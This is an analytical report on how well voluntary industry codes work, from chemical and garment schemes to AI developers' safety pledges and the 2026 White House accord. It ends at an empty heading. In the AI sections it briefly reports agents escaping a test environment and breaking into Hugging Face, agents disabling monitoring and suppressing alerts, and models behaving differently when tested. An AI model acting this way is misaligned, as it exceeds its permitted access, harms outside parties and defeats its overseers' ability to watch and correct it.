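Companies tend to publish flattering information when they can choose what to disclose. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research that found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions that companies voluntarily reported to the US government. The reported cuts may have been only greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna therefore based their own study of the 33/50 program on the emissions data that plants must disclose by law.

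Even accurate data may not change how companies behave. Emissions data for American chemical plants were public while Responsible Care's members did not improve faster than their rivals. Walmart had warnings about Tazreen from its own inspectors. In both cases, the people who had the information and cared about it lacked the power to penalize the companies.

EITI's *Assessing the Evidence* reached a similar result for five initiatives, including EITI itself, that ask governments to publish information on matters such as oil revenue, public construction and contracts. After collecting more than 300 documents and interviewing over two dozen people, the researchers concluded that it remained uncertain whether transparency and participation led to broader gains in accountability. These initiatives try to change public bodies, so the finding applies to companies only by analogy. But in both cases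 someone must be able to act on the information, since a citizen who reads a suspicious contract still needs a prosecutor, a court or an election to hold officials to account.

The Bangladesh Accord supplied that step by publishing inspection reports and requiring brands to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. Nobody has tested how much publishing the reports added to the effect of that requirement. A cheap experiment would randomly assign factories to have their reports published either immediately or six months later. Managers, workers and buyers would still receive every report immediately.

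### What the law adds

The RSPB found that schemes scored better when they ran alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34 percent had no low score on any question assessed, compared with 8 percent of all other schemes. Schemes under a threat of regulation had almost the same average score as those with actual regulation or incentives, 0.40 against 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

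The charity rightly calls this result only indicative. It had information about legal or financial pressure for just 39 percent of the schemes, and it grouped schemes without such pressure with those for which it had no information. Schemes with more published information also scored higher on average, so part of the gap may reflect better records. Two-thirds of the schemes with legal or financial pressure behind them still failed in at least one respect.

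Research on individual firms helps explain why law matters. Several American regulators have considered how far they can rely on companies to find and report their own violations. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* summarizes a 2008 working paper by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, which found that self-policing can help companies with good compliance records but is unlikely to improve those with a history of violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) add that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

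An industry's worst performers are the least likely to keep the promises they make when they sign a voluntary code, which is a serious problem for anyone who offers such a code as a way to reform them. A regulator that accepts these promises should probably keep inspecting the firms that made them, and inspect those with bad records most often.

The timing of the legal threat matters too. In cocoa, the threat of a labeling law faded once the industry had signed, well before the deadline for certification. A drafter could maintain the threat with a law that takes effect automatically unless an independent body confirms that the industry has met its target. Resources' *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* points out that companies lack a clear signal to change without a price or a legal requirement in view. It also makes the fair point that starting with a voluntary program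 can give firms and agencies practical experience with a new problem before anyone writes binding rules.

### Strict rules or many members

Anyone drafting a voluntary code has to weigh strictness against participation. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 127 studies of 23 programs, describes how stricter rules raise the cost of joining but can also make the program more effective and membership more credible.

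Take an invented industry of 100 plants that each emit 100 tons.

| Cut that the scheme requires | Plants that join | Total cut, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 90 | 450 |
| 20 percent | 50 | 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 500 |

The middle option looks best, but the totals don't show which plants joined. If the ten plants in the strict scheme were already planning to cut 45 tons each, the scheme added only 50 tons, not 500. If they would otherwise have cut nothing, the scheme added all 500 tons, and it might also demonstrate a technology that others copy.

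Real schemes don't show the trade-off clearly. The RSPB found no significant relationship between the ambition of a scheme's targets and the share of firms that joined, but it had scored ambition for fewer than 50 schemes, so it could easily have missed a relationship. It found a weak positive relationship between participation and meeting targets, perhaps because members become discouraged when many of their rivals stay out.

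A scheme can also report excellent compliance despite lax rules and low participation. Multinational food companies pledged to market food to children responsibly, and the monitors they hired found compliance above 90 percent. But such pledges typically counted a television program as children's viewing only if children under 12 made up at least 35 to 50 percent of the audience, and the companies accounted for a fairly small share of the world's packaged food sales. Children's exposure to advertising for unhealthy products fell only slightly.

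One response is to sort farms into tiers, as Rainforest Alliance has done. It now puts more weight on continuous improvement than on strict compliance. Batistic and colleagues report that some experts at the United Nations meeting doubted how effective this would be. Tiers can bring in farms that a strict rule would exclude, but farms need a deadline for reaching each one. Otherwise a farm can stay in the lowest tier indefinitely and sell under a similar name to farms in the highest.

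*Join In... and Drop Out* finds that companies are more likely to stay in a program when they have been transparent and put effort into it. A scheme might therefore keep more members by asking new ones for a public report or investment early, while they are still enthusiastic. However, companies that agree to this may be the ones that would have stayed anyway.

### Nine schemes side by side

In the next table, monitoring is strong if the company being monitored does not control the checks. A strong sanction makes a violator lose much of its business, and strong disclosure means publishing results for individual sites. Coverage is strong if the scheme reaches most of the industry or area where the harm occurs. A strong legal backstop lets someone outside the company enforce its promise.

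| Scheme | Monitoring | Sanction | Disclosure | Coverage | Legal backstop | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Weak | Weak | Strong, by law | Partial | Weak | No cut in pollution detected; probably fewer accidents |
| UN Global Compact | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | No visible gain in costly conduct among large US firms |
| Cocoa protocol | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Missed its targets; additional effect unknown |
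| Forest Stewardship Council | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Mostly no detectable effect on forest loss |
| RSPO, before 2018 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | A third less clearing, but only 21 square kilometers saved |
| Soy moratorium | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | 35 percent less clearing, about 18,000 square kilometers saved |
| Bangladesh Accord | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | About 90 percent of hazards repaired by 2018; no comparison group |
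| Alliance | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Small safety gains in a randomized trial of one program |
| Fair Food Program | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Large gains reported; no comparison group |

The sanction column matches the last column best. All four schemes with strong sanctions have some evidence of changed practice, and none of the three with weak sanctions clearly improved conduct that was expensive to change. Coverage explains much of the remaining difference between schemes. Certification slowed clearing on palm oil plantations by about the same percentage as the moratorium did on soy land, but the land under the moratorium had more forest left to clear.

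Nine cases are too few to establish this as a rule. Two of the four schemes with strong sanctions have no comparison group, and the effects can't be averaged because they are measured in different units. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the schemes turned out, and may call a sanction strong because the scheme succeeded. A fairer test would have two people score the features from the schemes' rules alone, then compare their scores before either sees the results.

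Several cases also break the pattern. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents with hardly any enforcement. The Alliance had strong sanctions, but its enforcement of the committee law produced only small safety gains. Zero-deforestation pledges covered most palm oil refining without a detectable additional effect, though the test was weak. The moratorium has the largest measured effect but lost most of its members in 2026, so a scheme's effect on conduct is a poor guide to how long the scheme will last.

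### Were the firms already willing to change?

A skeptic can argue that companies accept tough monitoring and penalties when they already intend to behave well. Strong features would then reflect good intentions, and this would explain the whole table without giving the rules any credit.

Some of the evidence fits. Cleaner companies adopted ISO 14001, and firms with bad records broke their promises to police themselves. Participants may also be willing to follow rules because doing so is profitable. The Tuck School of Business describes lobster fishermen in South Australia who lowered their catch limits and ended up with higher profits, less work and a healthier fishery. Rules that benefit the people who follow them need little enforcement, so a researcher who credited enforcement for their success would be mistaken.

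Willingness doesn't explain everything, though, because strict rules can also change the behavior of people who never wanted them. In Gujarat, random assignment put similar shares of willing and unwilling owners in both groups, and pollution still fell in the group with the new auditors. In the Alliance's trial, which also used random assignment, compliance rose even though factory owners had resisted the law. Soy farmers opposed the moratorium for years, yet clearing fell more where the moratorium applied than where it did not.

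In the soy and garment cases, traders and clothing brands agreed to strict rules, but much of the cost fell on farmers and factory owners who had not written them. This suggests a narrower version of the skeptic's argument, that companies may accept strong enforcement most readily when it applies mainly to their suppliers. The Accord and the Fair Food Program also bound the buyers by contract, but buyers accepted those terms only under heavy pressure.

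An evaluator should therefore ask who pays for compliance before giving a scheme credit for strict rules. A company that promises to discipline its suppliers has power over them as their customer. If it promises to restrain its own most profitable activity, somebody else has to hold it to that promise, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer.

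## How far AI companies have kept their safety pledges

Since 2023, AI developers have promised to restrain their most profitable activity, building and selling more capable models. They have mostly kept the parts of these pledges that cost little or help sell the product, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous.

### What companies promised the White House

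In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Only companies signed, and the White House set up no way to monitor them, so the arrangement is closer to a government-run voluntary program than to a multistakeholder initiative.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge, and looked for evidence only in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

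| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the model before release to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run the model | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images as such | 4 | 92% |
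| Report capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was 52 percent in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 and 53 percent in another version.

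The versions also differ on the security of model weights. One gives an average score of 17 percent in its summary but 23 percent in its results. The gap comes from Palantir, a data company, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but a chart shows with full marks. If Palantir scored zero, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent.

### One indicator, from pledge to score

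The seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety" teams, which try to stop people from misusing a product. It doesn't say what empowering them means. Wang and colleagues turned these words into a score in four steps:

1. They split the commitment into four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children.
2. They wrote a test for the first one. A company had to name such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.
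3. Two researchers scored each company separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. All four authors discussed any disagreement.
4. Google and Inflection passed, because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for a launch and let the teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero and lost one point in 30.

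The result depends heavily on the second step. A scorer who accepted the mere existence of a team would have passed more companies, and one who required a published budget might have passed none. Across the whole study, the two researchers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76 percent. About half the final scores were positive, and two people guessing at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vagueness.

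### Why the score measures disclosure

A company can score zero in this study because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting, so a company could fulfill the other seven without publishing anything. Secrecy is easiest to defend for the security of model weights, since publishing the details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights with public documents, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

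Some points are also too easy to earn. Many companies got full credit for marking AI-made sound and images because they make no models that produce either. Those four points are 13 percent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety because all belonged to the same government-run consortium.

A high score on a pledge is weak evidence that a company did the work well. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which reviewed the pledges after one year, OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of the model into a week.

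The same article quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who found that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have changed the program by then, or Wang and colleagues may have interpreted the pledge differently than Stein-Perlman did. Stein-Perlman said the pledge's wording is so vague that a program excluding many model problems arguably complies.

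The two sources agree on the range of dangers companies tested for. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself), which the pledge names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger the pledge names.

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show whether the pledges caused it. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, but many would have done so without a pledge, because that is how they sell their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect.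 The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also had the six highest scores, but companies that join such a body may already care more about safety.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of signing by scoring archived web pages from June 2023, before any company had signed, and by including developers that never signed. Suppose a signatory rose from 18 points to 22 by the end of 2024, while a similar company that didn't sign rose from 10 to 13. The signatory's final score of 73 percent would look good, but it would have gained only one point more than the other company, so the estimated effect of signing would be one point. Companies also signed at different times, so Apple, which signed in July 2024, could be part of the comparison group until then.

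### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out how a company will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. This promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not.

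The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine large developers, seven of which signed in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. Two years after signing, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China had not published one.

Five of the seven signatories have published a framework, while neither of the two developers that didn't sign, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, has done so. This difference may reflect national rules and habits rather than the effect of signing, since both non-signatories are Chinese, and so is one of the two signatories that published nothing. Law may also have played a part. The institute notes that companies published and updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on what such a framework must contain, though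 not all were in force when the institute made its comparison.

The frameworks differ in who can stop a release and whether anyone outside the company checks that it follows its own rules.

| Company | Version in force in June 2026 | Who decides | Outside audit of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | About once a year, on procedure but not on results |
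| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Company leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendation; a board committee can reverse the decision | Security measures only |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | No specific role named | None described |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | The Chief AI Officer | None described |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No specific role named | None described |

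xAI's framework states that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test identifies. A model could therefore fail a safety test and still go on sale without any breach of the framework.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't show that a company follows it, so someone has to check. The institute found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence, as it does for factory auditors. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use". Those tests came too late to prevent any harm the model might already have done inside the company, such as stealing data or sabotaging code.

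### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score.

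| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades are expert opinions about safety in general and don't measure how well companies keep promises. For example, Alibaba Cloud ranks above xAI, even though xAI has a framework and Alibaba Cloud doesn't. The experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and outsiders can't see how far they disagreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Two of the 37 indicators are odd measures of safe conduct: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit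 superintelligence.

The institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were true. Its grades are based only on evidence through June 3, 2026. The index is more useful as a record of the companies' written policies and how the wording has changed.

### Weaker promises to halt

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

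Anthropic has changed its safety pledges most clearly. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding promises about its own conduct with recommendations for the whole industry, including the decision to consider a pause. Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

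There is a serious argument for the condition about competitors. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, a less careful company may produce the same dangerous technology a few months later. The soy moratorium likewise depended on most of the market taking part.

The argument is weaker for harm that a company's own model would add. A second dangerous model can still do harm when a rival already has one, especially if the two have different flaws. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. Its board and the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to a risk its competitors already pose.

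When several leading companies write similar conditions into their pledges, each can cite the others as its reason to continue. The reviewers warn that this encourages a race to the bottom. Companies could avoid that race by promising to stop together at a named threshold and letting an outsider decide when one of them has reached it.

Weakening a promise is different from breaking it, and the index doesn't claim that any of the four companies crossed a danger threshold and carried on in breach of its policy at the time. Withdrawing a promise is also arguably more honest than leaving it on the website and ignoring it when it applies. But a company that can rewrite its promise whenever it likes never has to break it, as the cocoa industry showed when it changed the meaning of "certification".

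An evaluator should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of a company's pledge and compare the date of each change with the company's own test results. A company that relaxes a limit years before any model comes near it may have learned something about the risk. If it relaxes the limit a month before releasing a model that would have exceeded it, it is fairer to judge the company by the old version.

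Anthropic dropped its promise to stop but added the yearly outside review. The review is an improvement, though it covers procedure and can't restore the promise. In a multistakeholder initiative, campaigners could at least have bargained over this exchange, whereas the AI companies wrote these policies themselves and can revise them without anyone else's consent.

The change is harder to explain as a response to falling risk. The institute points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given stronger public warnings over the same period and puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 percent.

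### Early access for the UK's testers

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models before and after release in voluntary cooperation with the developers. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

That total doesn't show how often companies cooperate, because nobody has published the number of models that AISI wanted to test but couldn't. When a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models, the minister refused to provide a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five months later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos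 and Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Such access can produce useful information. In AISI's evaluation, a preview of Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026, without giving it to AISI first. The *Financial Times* reported this and also said that comparable American organizations got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The UK government avoided criticizing the company and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

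Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". But it is hard to show that Anthropic broke a pledge. In the White House commitments, companies promised outside testing for "major public releases", drawing on independent experts, but did not promise to give any particular government's testers access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so it may not count as a public release. Because danger is a good reason to restrict a model, a pledge that leaves out restricted models can easily miss the most dangerous ones.

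TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether this was one decision or a policy. That launch came three weeks later, on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. If the report is right, AISI's access now depends partly on a foreign government. The request may only delay AISI's tests, but tests that finish after release can't prevent a dangerous launch.

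A state tax law ended the soy moratorium, and a government that never joined a voluntary testing agreement can likewise end the testing, even when the company and the testers want to continue. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concludes that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require it for models sold in Britain, though a developer might respond by selling them only in other countries.

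### Promises kept at a cost

Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of commitment than a published policy. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract and offended a powerful customer to keep a limit it had set for itself, so the limit is hard to dismiss as symbolic.

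The case also shows how little such a limit may cover. Journalists later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic could refuse a contract, but it couldn't see how a customer used the model afterwards. A pledge that limits how customers use a model needs a way to monitor them, such as logs that an outside inspector can read.

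The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. An evaluator who looked only at the lost Pentagon contract would miss that the company that lost it had earlier given up a much broader restriction.

Restricted releases are more ambiguous evidence. Anthropic could have sold Mythos 5.1 to anyone, so limiting it to approved partners presumably lost the company some sales. But the restriction also reduces its legal risk and may please its partners. Governments can also impose restrictions. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under export controls. Because that order was mandatory, complying with it doesn't show whether Anthropic keeps voluntary promises.

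By the time of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. These statements committed nobody to act. A pause would begin only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same terms, which others could verify. The companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

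When a company halts a training run or shelves a model, an evaluator should ask whether an existing promise required it to. If so, the halt is evidence that the promise works. If the company stopped because a product was unreliable or an accident had frightened its customers, it might have done the same without any pledge. The evaluator should also consider how much the company gave up. Two weeks without training may hardly delay a product, while cancelling a launch that competitors are about to match could lose the company customers for good.

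Leakage can happen even within one company. If a company stops training one model but uses the same computers to train an equally capable one, it has paused a project without reducing the risk. An outside inspector would need to see the company's total computing use before, during and after the halt, and the conditions it had to meet before resuming.

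## What the record predicts for AI safety pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on controlling advanced AI models. If earlier schemes are a guide, the companies will set up the teams, audits and committees that the accord describes, but will seldom slow down or give up sales in response to the findings. AI differs from chemicals and clothing in ways that could make this prediction wrong, and new laws may affect the companies more than the accord does.

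### The White House accord, layer by layer

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What an outsider could measure | What is hard to measure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use | Known cases of a model breaking into other systems | Whether the controls would catch a model that hides its behavior | The internal team and the auditor |
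| An internal team that tests the controls | Its size and whom it reports to | Whether managers act on its warnings | The board committee |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Its name and what it may inspect | Whether it saw enough to find a serious failure | The board committee |
| An independent committee of the board | Its members and meeting dates | Whether it would stop a profitable release | Nobody |

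The most testable promise, in the first layer, is to ensure that companies' models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator could count such break-ins, but a company that monitors its models poorly will find fewer.

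The accord doesn't specify who pays for any of this, so presumably each company does. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, prescribes no test methods and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Gujarat's old pollution audits had stricter rules, and auditors there still falsely reported compliance.

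A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and no agency supervises it. The victim of a break-in has no claim under the accord and would have to sue under ordinary law.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves some questions unanswered. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is a good reason for not specifying methods, but it doesn't explain why companies can keep the results secret.

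### What the signatories have done since

On December 3, the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences for missing them, if any, are unknown.

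Companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had raised a similar problem with an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's audits and risk tests depended on prerequisites it did not state. Hiring an auditor early does no harm, since auditors need time to learn how a company's systems work. But a favorable report will mean little if nobody decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

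In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior.
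- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models, and can question the engineers. This is far more access than a factory auditor gets in two days, and more than the accord requires. Such access is evidence against any prediction that companies will do only the minimum. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators and announced the agreements the week California sued it, so legal and political pressure may explain the agreements better than the accord does.

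OpenAI also already had versions of at least two layers, but they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations since GPT-4. In May 2024 it created a safety committee of three directors and six employees, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). It later turned this into an independent board committee with the power to delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

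To measure what the accord adds, an evaluator should record what each signatory had in place before September 2026. Microsoft could serve as a comparison because its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Microsoft sets up similar audits on the same schedule, either the accord changed little or it also influenced companies that did not sign.

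### The Dumfries House Principles

On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Governments, universities and civil society groups helped draft the principles, which makes them closer to a multistakeholder initiative than the White House accord is.

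Most of the ten principles reported in ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) are too general for a company to clearly break, such as sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly and expanding opportunities for satisfying work. Two are more specific. One calls for rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and the other says humans must remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or freedom. But the first sets no threshold for a dangerous result, and a company might claim to meet the second by having an employee approve each decision in a few seconds.

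The published accounts mention no inspector, budget for checks, penalty or complaints procedure, and LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The principles may matter more as a draft for governments. WSOC-TV reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### The argument from past schemes

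The case for expecting little from these pledges has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Voluntary schemes without independent checks, strong penalties or a legal backstop have seldom changed conduct that is expensive to change.
2. AI safety pledges lack the same features.
3. AI companies will respond to these weaknesses much as other companies did.
4. They will therefore adopt cheap, visible measures and retreat from costly promises.

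The first premise rests on few cases. In the comparison of nine schemes, only three had weak sanctions, and one of those, Responsible Care, probably reduced accidents, which chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent. An AI developer likewise has reason to prevent its agents from attacking another company, because it can expect lawsuits and bad publicity if they do. But if a model helps a stranger design a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, and investigators may never trace it to the developer. The first premise is therefore stronger for misuse by customers than for accidents inside the company.

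The second premise describes the accord's text well but the companies' situation less accurately, because several governments now have laws that cover some of the same conduct.

The AI companies' record so far fits the conclusion, since they mostly kept the easy parts of their pledges and four of them weakened their promises to halt. But people who make this argument already know that record, so only the companies' later conduct can test the argument fairly.

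### How AI differs from chemicals and clothing

The third premise is the most doubtful, partly because the industry has so few leading companies. Six companies can negotiate with and watch one another more easily than the 1,500 in the Responsible Care study could. The soy moratorium also worked through a few large buyers. However, if AI developers agreed to slow down together, competition authorities might raise the same objection they raised against the soy traders.

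AI companies also depend on scarce staff who can resign or talk to journalists. OpenAI created its safety committee weeks after its top safety executive resigned. The committee was visible and fairly easy to set up, and later warnings from staff seem to have had less effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

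One company's accident can hurt the whole industry, which gives other companies a reason to restrain it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But a shared reputation makes free riding attractive, as the chemical industry showed. A shared reputation encourages care only if careful companies can penalize careless ones, and the accord gives them no way to do that.

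Other differences make the prediction more pessimistic. AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some security details secret, but that secrecy can also hide broken promises. They are also racing one another, with the government's encouragement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". An AI company that delays a release for a month may lose customers to a rival, whereas a chemical company that fixed a leaky valve usually paid only for the repair.

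Measurement is also harder. OpenAI acknowledges that an evaluation can understate what a model can do if testers use an unsuitable harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Factory managers may unlock an exit for the day of an audit, but an AI model may itself behave differently during a test, so an auditor can get a false result even from an honest company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

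The worst harms could also be permanent, so evaluators cannot wait for outcomes to show whether the pledges work. Suppose a pledge halves the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent a year to 2.5 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 78 percent with the pledge and 60 percent without it. Because the first probability is only 1.3 times the second, a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the pledge worked. Evaluators have to judge conduct instead, such as whether a company fixes a failure before it releases the model.

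### The nuclear operators' institute

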